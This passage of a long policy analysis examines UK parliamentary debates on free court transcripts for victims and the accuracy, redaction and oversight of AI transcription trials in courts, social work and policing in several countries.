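| Lords Amendment 3, Victims and Courts Bill | Sentencing remarks online within 14 days of anyone's request | Commons rejected it on 25 March; Lords gave way on 15 April after a vote |
| Amendment 17, Courts and Tribunals Bill | Free magistrates' court transcripts for victims within 14 days | Lost 5 to 8 in committee on 23 April |
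| New clause 12, Courts and Tribunals Bill | Free summings-up and bail decisions for victims within 14 days | Withdrawn on 28 April |

### The two Lords amendments

Peers added both amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill on 10 March, against the government's wishes. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, moved the first, which passed by 273 votes to 180, according to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Claire Waxman's office called it "the Commissioner's amendment" in the Victims' Commissioner's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

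An earlier list of amendments from UK Parliament shows that Brinton first asked for summings-up. She then replaced them with routes to verdict, the lists of questions that judges give juries. The government received the new text only the day before the debate. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, suggested that Brinton might have been misinformed about what a route to verdict contains. Levitt told peers that it is typically about ten lines long and that the jury never gives its answers, so a victim would learn only the questions (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

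Levitt was right that this would tell victims little. But she also said that juries almost always get the questions on paper, so nobody needs to transcribe them. A court could photocopy the page for very little money, and whether it should do so doesn't depend on how accurate AI transcription is.

Her objection to transcripts of bail decisions was stronger. The judge usually just grants bail with conditions or refuses it, and the Victims' Code already entitles victims to hear the outcome within five working days, sooner than the amendment's 14 days. Levitt accepted that victims sometimes hear late. Enforcing the existing right would help them more than a transcript that arrives a week later.

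Lord Keen, a Conservative, proposed Amendment 3, which would have required courts to publish Crown Court sentencing remarks online within 14 days of a request from anyone. Courts would first have had to tell victims that they could request anonymity, and protect the identities of those who did (UK Parliament). The amendment Keen had won in January allowed online publication but did not require it.

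### The government's reasons

The Commons rejected all seven Lords amendments to the bill on 25 March, according to Vaz's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). PoliticsHome's *Labour MPs Told To Block Amendments* (2026) reported that Labour had told its MPs to vote down the changes on transcripts. The Commons' formal reason for rejecting both transcript amendments was that they would put "undue pressure" on the resources of HMCTS and the Judicial Office, which supports judges.

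Alex Davies-Jones, the victims minister, gave fuller reasons in the debate. She said the courts were preparing to give all victims free sentencing remarks from spring 2027, and new duties would take staff away from that work. Publishing remarks online would also require more careful anonymisation than sending them to a victim, because staff would have to remove indirect clues to people's identities as well as names. "Current AI-based tools cannot reliably carry out anonymisation" of such sensitive material, she said, so trained staff have to review every transcript (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026)).

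Levitt had made the same point on 10 March, and added that research suggested staff need about 45 minutes to review each hour of a transcript before publication. Neither minister identified the research or the AI tools. Both were describing the tools available now, so their statements don't conflict with David Lammy's February plan to use AI for anonymisation.

Davies-Jones also told MPs that the government was "willing to go further" and would see what it could do when the bill returned to the Lords. Sarah Champion, a Labour MP who supported the bill, said she was confused about why the minister was rejecting the amendments. The Conservative Steve Barclay asked why the government hadn't consulted before legislating. Davies-Jones answered that ministers knew what victims wanted but still had to establish what was possible and whether transcripts of cases that end in acquittal should come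 next.

Nick Timothy, the shadow justice secretary, argued for publication for a different reason, which was that journalists, campaigners and the public need transcripts to detect patterns across many cases. He cited the failure to confront grooming gangs (Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates). The right to free sentencing remarks doesn't meet this need, because only victims who ask receive them. The government's replies focused on cost and harm to victims. Those are reasonable objections to Amendment 3, but they leave journalists and researchers without an alternative.

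### The vote on 15 April

Levitt opened the Lords debate with the government's case against both amendments, then described the study. She said that victims needed better access to information "particularly in cases that do not result in a conviction", and presented the study as part of the solution. She added that any use of AI would have to be highly accurate and protect information where necessary, and that further reform would then be based on evidence (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Her speech gave complainants in acquittal cases more hope than the study's terms justified.

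Brinton said she had not retabled Amendment 1 because of the progress made, including the previous day's announcement. She understood the study to cover redaction as well as accuracy and cost, and she accepted that the courts couldn't easily expand the present, expensive system. Her party would watch for the results and had already tabled an amendment to the Courts and Tribunals Bill. The Lords then dropped Amendment 1 without a vote.

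She also said that people too often discourage victims from staying in court after giving evidence by telling them it is "a bad look" that might put the jury off. Levitt said she had personal experience of this and would see what she could do. In March she had promised to work with officials so that victims know they can generally stay, in some cases behind a screen or by remote link. That could help some victims sooner than a transcript would, though not those who can't bear to watch.

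Keen pressed Amendment 3. He argued that publication would let victims, journalists and the public see the reasons for sentences, and that this mattered more now that the Sentencing Act had, in his view, effectively abolished prison terms of a year or less. He complained that the government had promised to go further but had only rejected his amendment. Levitt said she had repeatedly tried and failed to arrange a meeting with the Conservative front bench.

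Levitt objected mainly that under Amendment 3 a victim could ask for anonymity but couldn't stop publication. Within 14 days of a stranger's request, the police or prosecutors would have to find every victim in the case, explain the request and wait for an answer, and someone would then have to redact the text.

The timetable is a serious flaw, since a victim who took ten days to reply would leave the court four days for redaction. The lack of a veto is a weaker objection. Judges give sentencing remarks in open court, and victims have no general veto over press reports of them. The courts already publish some remarks online in cases of public interest. Keen's earlier version let victims prevent publication, but he replaced that with anonymity before the March vote.

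Keen lost by 209 votes to 260. By his count, 55 Liberal Democrat peers helped pass the amendment in March, but 56 voted against it in April. If those 56 had abstained, he would have won by 209 to 204.

Brinton said her party took its position because of the risk to victims and witnesses. She said it had been "very concerned" about this in March too, but that doesn't explain why its peers voted for the amendment then. Keen called the change "a little wobble". A likelier explanation is that the Liberal Democrats had won enough elsewhere in the bill by the time they changed position. They had secured the study, a review of support for families bereaved by homicide abroad, and more time for victims to challenge sentences. Nobody in the debate described this as a deal, so it is hard to know how much the study influenced them.

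The House of Lords' *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) shows that by 22 April the two Houses disagreed only about the costs of private prosecutions. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). The Act contains neither of the Lords' transcript clauses and creates no new duty to provide transcripts. The government's press release, *Victims come first in new justice law* (2026), mentions free transcripts of sentencing remarks only under "wider action", because the right to them comes from the Sentencing Act.

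### More time to challenge a sentence

The Victims and Courts Act relaxes the 28-day deadline for asking the Attorney General to refer a sentence to the Court of Appeal for being too low. A Conservative MP told the Commons on 25 March that victims who can't get a transcript in time are severely constrained in challenging a sentence. Brinton called the two subjects "inextricably linked".

Some victims have missed the deadline because nobody told them about it. Tracey Hanson's son Josh died in an unprovoked knife attack in 2015. After his killer's sentencing, she learned of the scheme from another bereaved parent only hours before the deadline. She submitted her request on the evening of the 28th day, and the Attorney General's Office rejected it because it arrived after office hours.

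Under the new provisions, the Court of Appeal can accept a late application if a victim or a close relative of a dead victim asked for it within six months of the sentence, and accepting it is in the interests of justice. The Victims' Code must also provide for victims to be told about the scheme. The change covers only sentences passed after it takes effect, which Levitt expected later in 2026.

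The press release describes the new limit as "up to six months", but victims don't get six months automatically. Levitt's examples of good reasons for lateness were being in hospital and not having heard of the scheme in time. She did not mention waiting for a transcript. The phrase "interests of justice" is broad enough for the court to accept that reason, but until it does, anyone who waits beyond 28 days to read the judge's remarks risks being too late. If the court accepts it, even the slowest service available today, at 18 to 20 days, would be quick enough, and the main benefit of AI to these victims would be a lower price.

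### Magistrates' courts and summings-up

The Courts and Tribunals Bill is a separate, larger bill that, among other things, changes appeals from magistrates' courts. One MP said in the March debate on transcripts that these courts would have to start recording their hearings once the bill passed, and added that AI "is always said to be the solution, but for once it might be" (Westminster Brief).

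The bill's second schedule provided for magistrates' court transcripts "on payment of a fee". Jessica Brown-Fuller, the Liberal Democrats' justice spokesperson, proposed in Amendment 17 to make them free for victims and set a 14-day deadline. She quoted the campaigner Charlotte Meijer, who had told the committee that if magistrates' courts were going to record hearings, the transcripts should be free too.

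Kieran Mullan supported the amendment for the Conservatives. In TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 2* (2026), he argued that it is "not sustainable" for a transcript to exist, and perhaps for the defendant to have it, while the victim goes without. He added that the bill would send more serious cases to magistrates, whose sentences victims can't challenge as unduly lenient. Siân Berry of the Green Party said a transcript would let victims review the evidence more dispassionately than when they heard it live.

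Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, told the committee the amendment was unnecessary. The bill would insert a new section 108S into the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980, allowing court rules to provide free transcripts to anyone the Secretary of State directs. She said this already achieved "the intended effect".

Section 108S achieves only part of what Amendment 17 sought. The amendment would have given every victim a right to a free transcript, with a deadline for providing it. Section 108S lets a minister decide who gets one and doesn't require the minister to give one to anybody. The power is still useful, because a future justice secretary could make these transcripts free without another Act of Parliament. There is also a practical reason to wait, since Sackman expected recording to spread only over time. The committee rejected the amendment by eight votes to five.

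Five days later Brown-Fuller moved new clause 12, which revived Brinton's original request for summings-up and bail decisions. Sackman replied that a summing-up cannot explain the verdict and might confuse a victim who lacked the context of the whole trial (TheyWorkForYou). The judge's summary of the evidence is nonetheless the shortest way to give some of that context to a complainant who missed most of the trial, though some victims would no doubt find it confusing.

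Mullan suggested a cheaper method. Judges presumably write out much of what they are going to say, so the court could start from the judge's text and check it quickly against the recording. The idea is worth testing alongside AI. Judges may depart from their notes, and a transcript has to record what they said, but the notes would at least give a checker, or the software, the correct names and legal terms.

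Brown-Fuller withdrew the clause on the basis that the government would continue its work on transcripts. On 15 June a Liberal Democrat MP tabled a non-binding motion calling for free transcripts for victims in every court. It had gathered 45 signatures by the autumn, most from Liberal Democrats, according to UK Parliament's *Free court transcripts* (2026).

The Courts and Tribunals Bill is not yet law. It passed the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the Lords on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) reported that the government abandoned its plan to remove juries from cases likely to end in a sentence of under three years in early October, so the text that the committee debated in April is not a reliable guide to the final Act. Ministers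 can't use the proposed power to make magistrates' court transcripts free until Parliament passes the bill.

### Redacting what anyone could have heard

During the debate on Amendment 17, Mullan asked why transcripts need redaction at all, and why people should worry more about a transcript than about the hearing itself. He argued that anybody can sit in a public courtroom and write down every word, and that if the judge restricts reporting, the restriction applies to whoever publishes the details, however they learned them.

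Sackman answered that it depends on the context. She said that redaction is especially important in family law, and that judges should spend their time on trials instead of checking transcripts. This didn't really answer Mullan's point, because family courts mostly sit in private and he was asking about open court. Saving judges' time is a good reason to want accurate transcripts, but it doesn't explain removing accurate words from them.

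Brown-Fuller gave a better answer, though she opposed the government on the amendment itself. A transcript might leave out a victim's address but mention the shop at the end of her road, which someone could use to find her. Levitt had given peers a similar example in March. Officials call it jigsaw identification when several harmless-looking details together reveal who a person is.

A stranger in the public gallery could piece together the same details, but few people attend most trials, and they forget much of what they hear. Anyone can copy an online transcript and search it years later. Mullan's argument against redaction is therefore weak for published transcripts, such as those in Amendment 3, but much stronger for a transcript that goes only to the victim, who already knows her own name and street. Even that transcript may need redactions to protect other victims or witnesses, and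 she could pass it on.

Levitt told peers that publishing remarks takes significantly more work than giving them to the victim, and her figure of 45 minutes of review for each hour of transcript was for publication. It would be wrong to assume that every free transcript a victim requests needs as much review.

Even for publication, the review is manageable when the text is short. A typical set of sentencing remarks lasts about 15 minutes, judging by its price, so the review would take about 11 minutes. Ten thousand sets would take 1,875 hours, or little more than a year's work for one full-time employee. That excludes finding and consulting victims, which is probably the larger burden, but it makes Levitt's warning that even a "modest increase" would strain the courts look exaggerated. But for a ten-day trial with 50 hours of speech, the review alone would take 37.5 hours, a full working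 week.

AI transcription would not remove this work. The table combines Levitt's figure with one transcription company's estimate of typing time and the rough estimate given earlier for correcting an AI draft.

| Staff time per hour of speech | Typed by a person | AI draft, corrected by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the text | 5 hours | 1.5 to 2.25 hours |
| Reviewing it for publication | 0.75 hours | 0.75 hours |
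| Total | 5.75 hours | 2.25 to 3 hours |

On these figures, AI would roughly halve the total, and the review's share of the work would rise from 13% to between a quarter and a third. If the software needed no correction, only the review would remain. Correcting and redacting in a single pass might save some time, but someone listening for a misheard word may not notice that a street name identifies a witness.

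If the ministry brings transcription in-house, it will also have to pay for the redaction that suppliers' prices now cover. Sackman told the committee that AI's ability to help with redaction "has to be properly studied", and gave this as a reason for the study. The April announcement, however, had described the study's aims in terms of accuracy, time and cost. Software could probably learn to find most names and addresses. A detail such as "the shop at the end of the road" is harder to catch, because it identifies the victim only to somebody who knows the area.

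## Trials of AI transcription in other courts and public services

Ministers had no results of their own to show Parliament that spring, but the Irish Courts Service has since reported a 2.2% error rate for AI transcripts of ordinary court hearings. That is good for courtroom speech, but more than four times the 0.5% that the Ministry of Justice's contract seems to allow human transcribers.

### The Irish test

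The Irish system, the DAR AI Assistant, transcribes the courts' digital audio recordings. Officials feared that strong accents, dialects and local expressions would cause errors, so they tested it on audio from courthouses across the country, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). People checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 word errors.

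An error count of 585 in 30,000 words gives a rate of 1.95%, not 2.2%, and the rate was lower if the checkers read more than 30,000 words. A rate of 2.2% would require a total of about 26,600 words. The Courts Service may have averaged the rates for separate recordings, so that a short recording with many errors counted as much as a long one with few, or it may have left some words out of the calculation. The difference hardly matters for the Crown Court, because an hour of speech would contain roughly 175 errors at the lower rate and 200 at the higher, and the contract seems to allow only 45.

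How the checkers worked matters more, because it could have made the Irish figure too low or too high. If they listened while reading the software's text, they probably missed some errors, since people tend to hear what is on the page. But they may also have counted differences that weren't mistakes. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), a study of speech recognition for British public services, found that some apparent errors came from spacing, spelling or different ways of writing the time.

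The sample was also small. At 150 words a minute, 30,000 words is three hours and twenty minutes of speech. If it came from 20 ten-minute extracts, and error rates varied between them by the 3 percentage points assumed earlier for Crown Court hearings, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points either way. The true average could then be 1% or 3%, though probably not 0.5%.

The most useful finding for HMCTS is that poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. NatWest's researchers found the same when they added noise and other voices to recordings of British speakers, and the Irish test in real courtrooms supports this. The Courts Service has a separate project to improve its sound equipment. One of its risk assessments suggested giving the software special dictionaries and adjusting it over time. This should help with place names but can't recover words the microphone missed.

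#### A search aid, not a record

Judges and staff will use these transcripts to find a passage in a long recording and then listen to it. A spokesman gave the example of looking for one exchange in a five-hour sitting. The Courts Service will train users to check the text against the audio before relying on it. It doesn't plan to give anyone the transcripts as a record of a hearing, and the tool will not replace the outside companies that make transcripts.

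For this purpose, an error rate of 2.2% is probably good enough. Someone who searches for a discussion of a car will usually find it even if one word in 45 is wrong. A search for a surname is more likely to fail, because speech recognisers often get names wrong. A user who finds nothing may then conclude that nobody mentioned the person.

In March 2026 the service told the Irish parliament that it proposed to use the tool to extract information for judges from recordings, according to RTÉ's *'We're not going to have hologram judge', AI Committee told*. By July the tool had passed its initial tests, and the service planned a limited introduction in September and October "subject to readiness", according to the Irish Examiner's *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*. On 23 September the tool was still moving to a small live pilot. No results from that pilot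 have been found.

The Courts Service has been unusually open about AI tools that didn't work. It told the Irish Examiner for the article *'A powerful tool'* that it had held back a staff chatbot and a tool for anonymising judgments, because several trials had fallen short on accuracy, completeness or risk. In June it also found that an assistant for helping judges with case documents was unfit for purpose. This openness makes its favourable report on transcription more believable. The article reports the service as saying that the audio assistant "remains authoritative", but the service almost certainly meant the recording, since it tells users to check the text against the audio.

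Ireland is also testing AI translation, mainly for small procedural matters that would otherwise wait for an interpreter. Court trials will still use human interpreters. The published transcription figures don't separate hearings with interpreters from the rest, so they don't show how well the software works when two languages alternate.

### Courts in the United States and the Philippines

An Ohio county court has gone further than Ireland by using AI to draft official transcripts. Court News Ohio reported in July 2025 that an employee named Riedel finds the recording, puts it into the software and gets a Word document. Judge Andrew Ballard had looked for help because transcript requests, many with deadlines, were overwhelming Riedel. The court still has to certify the finished transcript, and Ballard said "nothing is certified straight from AI".

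This is close to how AI might work in the Crown Court, with software drafting from an existing recording and a person taking responsibility for the result. Riedel works at the court whose hearings she transcribes, so she probably knows the judges' voices, as well as the lawyers' names that an outside checker would have to look up. The court's experience shows that the arrangement is workable in a small court, but it has published no error rate or measurement of the time saved, so it is unclear how many errors remain in the certified text.

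In North Dakota, a proposed change to the court rules led to a dispute over using audio recordings and speech recognition in place of court reporters. Government Technology reported in 2025 that opponents had submitted two transcripts of a 14 November 2024 hearing in Bismarck, one by a certified reporter and one by an outside company's software. Comparing the two methods on the same hearing is a good idea, but one hearing chosen by opponents can't show how the software usually performs.

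One opponent complained that the software doesn't identify speakers and transcribes heavy accents poorly, and mentioned an earlier state pilot that aimed for 93% accuracy. If that target refers to words, it allows 630 errors an hour, 14 times what the British contract seems to allow. Critics also cited a Stanford University study with error rates of 19% and higher. This is almost certainly the 2020 comparison of five companies' speech recognisers on Black and white Americans' speech, and recognisers have improved greatly since then. The complaint about identifying speakers is harder to dismiss, because better word recognition doesn't solve that problem.

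On 4 December 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that state law doesn't require certified court reporters to prepare deposition transcripts, according to the ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026). In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial, usually outside a courtroom. The ruling gives lawyers more freedom to use AI, but it doesn't cover trials or provide evidence of how accurate AI is. Lawyers for both sides normally attend a deposition, so they are well placed to notice an answer that was transcribed wrongly, unlike a victim who missed most of a Crown Court trial.

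The Philippines has tried AI transcription on a much larger scale, in a year-long Supreme Court pilot covering the Sandiganbayan, the country's anti-corruption court, and 41 other courts. In May 2025 Chief Justice Alexander Gesmundo told a convention of court stenographers that every court would get the software that year, according to the Manila Bulletin's *All courts set to use Artificial Intelligence-powered voice-to-text transcription* (2025). The rollout suggests that the court has confidence in the software, but it is weaker evidence of the software's quality, since no accuracy figures from the pilot appear to be public.

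| Court system | What it tried | Published accuracy | Who checks the text | Official record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Recordings from courthouses nationwide | 2.2% word error rate | The judge or staff member using it | No |
| Ohio county court | Drafts for requested transcripts | None known | Court staff | Yes, once certified |
| North Dakota | Opponents compared two transcripts of one hearing | None known; an earlier pilot aimed for 93% | Not known | In dispute in 2025 |
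| Philippines | Year-long pilot in 42 courts | None known | Not known | Not known |

The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit organisation that advises American state courts, has also studied AI transcription. *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (Williamsburg Independent, October 2026) described AI-assisted transcription as a promising way to make transcripts more available. The centre also identified risks, but no error rates from its work have been found. The study therefore suggests that American courts are interested, but it can't yet help HMCTS decide whether the software is accurate enough.

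Some members of Congress want a fuller investigation. The US Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Roger Wicker, would set up a task force on speech recognition in the courts. The US House of Representatives' *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (2026) would require the task force to report whether the software alters the words of people with an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment, and whether using AI raises or lowers costs for the people involved in a case. The Ministry of Justice could usefully adopt both questions for its Crown Court study.

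### Social workers' notes

In Britain, most of the published experience comes from social work rather than the courts. Social workers record a conversation with a family or an adult who needs care, and the software transcribes it and usually writes a summary or fills in a form. *Transcribing trust* (2025), by Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, groups Justice Transcribe with these tools. They include Minute, which the government's own AI team built for councils, and Magic Notes, from the company Beam.

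The institute published its study of these tools, *Scribe and prejudice?*, in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. They asked how the tools affected note-taking, workload, responsibility and the experience of care.

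Many of the social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time. Parker accepted that this could give them considerably more time with the people in their care, but warned in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. In the worst example in the study, a summary recorded suicidal thoughts that the person had never expressed. A false entry can influence decisions about someone's care for years, because other professionals who read it will have no reason to doubt it.

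The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that the social workers all took responsibility for what the tools wrote, but differed greatly on how reliable the tools were and what human checking meant. For HMCTS, "a person will review the transcript" could likewise mean listening to all of the audio or skimming the text for nonsense. Skimming is much cheaper but would miss most of the errors that read plausibly.

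The study criticised councils' approach to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Its recommendations, summarised by Social Work Today, include a national centre to gather evidence on AI in public services and clear guidance on using AI in legally required procedures. The institute also wants councils to define what a tool should achieve before buying it.

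Interviews can show that serious errors happen and that people check in different ways, but not how often. A false record of suicidal thoughts in one of every hundred summaries would be alarming, but if the rate were one in a million, such errors might be rarer than the mistakes social workers make when they write from memory. Measuring the error rate is urgent because the tools are already common. Social workers at 85 local authorities use them, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through one healthcare platform.

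The interviewees were also the people who use the tools, not those whose words go into the records. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes public attitudes as heavily underexplored compared with those of staff. A Crown Court study would make the same mistake if it asked typists and judges whether they like the software but did not ask witnesses whether it recorded their evidence correctly.

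#### When the recording no longer exists

Social workers' notes can become evidence in the family courts, which may decide whether to remove a child from its parents. In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned, in a blog post by its deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, that AI tools put the integrity of these notes at risk. Hilborne (2026) reported the argument in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*.

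Lefley made two main points. First, tools that use large language models can fill in silences and unclear passages with plausible words, which makes their output more complete but also more likely to contain something nobody said. Second, some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default, so if a parent later denies having expressed suicidal thoughts, the court has no recording to check.

The same gap can help a dishonest parent, who can claim that an accurate record is wrong, knowing that nobody can prove otherwise. Lefley called this the "liar's dividend". JUSTICE wants judges, lawyers, social workers, regulators and people who have been through care proceedings to help set standards, including how long to keep audio. It accepts that privacy and storage limit how much the authorities can keep.

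Lefley thought it unrealistic to expect the companies that sell these tools to change their design. That may be too pessimistic, at least about deletion, because councils are large customers and could make a longer retention period a condition of the contract. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress in their joint procedure that the original audio should be kept when AI transcribes it for a criminal case.

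Her example of a harmful error is the one from the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, so the two warnings shouldn't count as separate evidence that such errors are common. But her argument about deletion doesn't depend on how common they are, because a single disputed sentence can decide a case, and without the audio a judge can only guess who is right.

Crown Court transcripts are much less vulnerable to the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss genuine records as fake. The courts keep recordings for at least a year, and often much longer, so the problem would arise only in older cases.

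#### Police calls and interviews

Hertfordshire Constabulary tried an automated tool that transcribed calls and wrote summaries and draft reports, but later stopped using it, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). The reason for stopping isn't clear, so the case isn't evidence that the tool failed.

The study gives the example in a list of benefits and risks for people to discuss. One risk is that software may be less accurate when a victim is crying. Another is that an officer who reads the text later won't remember the whole conversation and would have to spend time correcting it against the audio. Victims may also consent to a recording without knowing that the software makes mistakes or that someone could later use its text to cross-examine them.

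All of these apply to Crown Court evidence except consent, since a court records a hearing whether or not the witness agrees. Crying deserves particular attention because distress is common in trials for rape and other violent crimes, and victims of these crimes have campaigned hardest for transcripts.

### What evaluations have left out

*Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a wider review, found the same lack of evidence across administrative, civil and family justice. Sargeant wrote the review, published in July, for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that also founded and helps to fund the Ada Lovelace Institute. It identified 45 tools in use or development, only seven of which had any public evaluation data, according to *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026). Twelve of the tools were for courts and tribunals, covering transcription,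 scheduling and other administrative tasks.

Sargeant found that evaluations usually measured efficiency and how well a tool did its task. Many relied on staff's own estimates of time saved. None of the studies in the review measured what happened to people in the UK whose cases went through an AI-assisted process, or whether the effects differed between groups. The review acknowledges that efficiency matters to those people, because a faster system is easier to use. But measuring speed would not show whether a faster service was also making more mistakes about people with strong accents.

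For transcripts, this suggests asking victims whether the text answered their questions, whether they understood it and whether it arrived in time to challenge a sentence. HMCTS could already ask hundreds of people, because victims of rape and other sexual offences have been able to apply for free transcripts of sentencing remarks since May 2024. Human typists make those transcripts, so a survey now would give a baseline for comparison if AI later took over.

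The review's most worrying finding is that no evaluation of a UK deployment that Sargeant found had examined whether human oversight was effective or could last in practice. Almost every official statement on AI transcription relies on that oversight as a safeguard. The correction experiments described earlier are a reason to doubt that it is effective or can last. The review excluded criminal justice, but Sargeant expects its findings to apply there too, and nothing about a Crown Court checker's job makes that unlikely.

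Some other uses of AI depend less on catching every error. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has said that judges use it to spot combinations of details in draft judgments that might identify someone, Sargeant reports. Ireland held back its tool for anonymising judgments, and British ministers have said that current tools can't anonymise reliably. These positions are compatible, because a detail that software misses reaches the public only if nobody else is checking for it. A judge who uses software as an extra check is no worse off when it misses something, provided that the judge still reads just as carefully. HMCTS could use software to suggest redactions to transcripts well before it is safe to let software do all the redacting.

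### Verbatim transcripts and summaries

The false record of suicidal thoughts appeared in a summary. A program that writes summaries has to decide what matters and put it into new words, so it can make mistakes even when the transcript is perfect. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* quotes researchers who compare such a tool to an extra clinician in the room who makes judgements and assumptions, rather than to a stenographer. A Crown Court transcript won't have this kind of distortion as long as nobody asks a language model to shorten or tidy it.

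Speech recognition software can invent words even when it isn't summarising. The recogniser that Harrington and colleagues tested produced words for most of the unintelligible passages, so Lefley's warning about tools that fill gaps applies fully to the Crown Court. The simplest remedy would be for the software to mark doubtful passages as inaudible, although the transcript would then look less complete.

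Checking also differs. Harrington and colleagues point out that when a tool such as Justice Transcribe produces a summary, users may check only the summary. If probation officers rarely opened the full transcripts, the ministry could learn little about transcript errors even from a complete log of the officers' corrections.

A social worker or probation officer remembers the conversation and can often check a short summary without listening again. Someone checking a trial transcript usually has only the audio to go on, which is one reason to distrust claims that time savings in social work will carry over to the courts. However, courts could save more time than social workers do, even if checking is slow and careful. The software saves social workers only the time it takes to write notes, whereas typing an hour of speech in full can take from four to ten hours, according to research cited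 by Harrington and colleagues.

The Crown Court could follow the Irish approach before the software meets the standard for official transcripts. Court staff could use unchecked AI text to find the part of a trial that a victim wants, and a typist could then transcribe just that part from the audio. Errors in the AI text would do much less harm, because no victim or judge would rely on it as a record of what somebody said. At eScribers' lowest rate, a transcript of twenty minutes of evidence would cost £54.50 before VAT, compared with £817.50 for a five-hour court day. The ministry would first have to change its arrangements with suppliers, since eScribers currently sells only transcripts of whole court events.

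## Crown Court transcription from June to December 2026

By early December 2026, almost eight months after the ministry announced its Crown Court study, there were no known results or date for releasing them. Questions the April announcement left open, such as how many hearings the study covers and what error rate would count as a pass, still had no known answers.

Eight months isn't long for such research, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that something has gone wrong. The immigration tribunal test is more worrying, because HMCTS finished it almost two years ago and no error rate has been made public. The Crown Court study's error rate could also go unpublished. The National Audit Office published the fullest recent account of Justice Transcribe in October, but that account covers probation meetings.

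Broadcasters already show some Crown Court sentencing remarks, so outside researchers could type up a few dozen and compare their transcripts with the output of commercial speech recognisers. This would show roughly how well current software handles the easiest part of a hearing, though not how well Justice Transcribe works.

### The responses to the Leveson review

In June David Lammy, then justice secretary, announced AI assistants for Crown Court judges at London Tech Week, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). Scottish Legal News reported that the ministry planned to try AI for analysing case material, doing legal research and finding cases ready for trial. These tools are meant to reduce the backlog by speeding up trial preparation. Victims receive transcripts after the trial, so transcribing for them does not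 reduce the backlog, which may explain why the two official responses to the Leveson review contain so little about transcription.

The judges responded first, on 17 July. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) answers 33 of Leveson's 180 recommendations, but none of those 33 is about transcription. The closest is recommendation 39, which would let a proposed juryless division of the Crown Court sit in any courtroom with suitable access and recording facilities. The judges supported this in principle, but the government has since dropped its plan to limit jury trials.

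The judges commented only on the Lady Chief Justice's own responsibilities and left policy to ministers, so their silence on transcription doesn't amount to a rejection. Their own estimate of how long it takes to approve transcripts would still have been useful, because ministers have repeatedly given this work as a reason to limit free transcripts. The judges opposed recommendation 23, that they routinely offer defendants an advance indication of their sentence, partly because it would require extra preparation. They would probably also object to AI drafts that took longer to approve than typed ones.

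An annex to the response covers AI in general terms. A group of judges and criminal justice agencies had agreed that AI needs strong guardrails, transparency and strict rules on confidentiality and data, and that it must assist human decision-making without replacing it. The last principle does little to keep transcripts accurate. If a speech recogniser drops a "not", people still make the decisions, but a judge or a victim may rely on the wrong words.

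The government's full response followed on 12 October. Hilborne (2026), in *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market*, reports that it accepted several recommendations on AI, including that AI should help the courts with translation and transcription. Hilborne doesn't give the transcription recommendation's number or mention any conditions attached to it. The response did attach conditions to some other recommendations, such as match-funding training for duty solicitors, which the government agreed to in principle, subject to more evidence and the next spending review.

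The Ministry of Justice's press release accompanying the response, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), doesn't mention transcription. It announced £17.4 million for first hearings by video link from police stations and up to £5 million for staff who keep cases on track. The ministry also proposed to let broadcasters show proceedings in the Administrative Court and sentencing remarks by the Chief Magistrate. Broadcasts open the courts to the public without the need for a transcript, but they cover few cases and don't give victims a written record.

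The acceptance is still a step forward, because the government's interim response in February left transcription out. But "help with transcription" could mean a search tool for court staff, a draft for a typist or a finished transcript for a victim, and these need very different levels of accuracy. The government also accepted the recommendation before publishing anything from the study meant to show whether the software is accurate enough. If the results are poor, ministers will have to explain why they accepted it so early, which gives officials a reason to present weak results favourably.

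Alex Norris had replaced Lammy as justice secretary by October. Sarah Sackman, who commissioned the study, was still the courts minister, so the change of justice secretary did not necessarily disrupt it.

### The Southwark ruling

While the ministry studied AI transcripts, Judge Nicholas Rimmer let six barristers at Southwark Crown Court record the trial they were working on and transcribe it with AI software. He called this "something of a leap into uncharted territory". Rose (2026) reported the decision on 28 September in *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*.

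The barristers needed permission because section 9 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981 makes it a contempt to use a sound recorder in court, or to bring one in for that purpose, unless the court agrees. It is also a contempt to play such a recording to the public or to break the conditions of the court's permission. The Crown Court can jail someone for up to two years for contempt. Section 9 exempts recordings for official transcripts, so HMCTS can run its own recorders without asking each judge, and it could presumably put those recordings through Justice Transcribe on the same basis.

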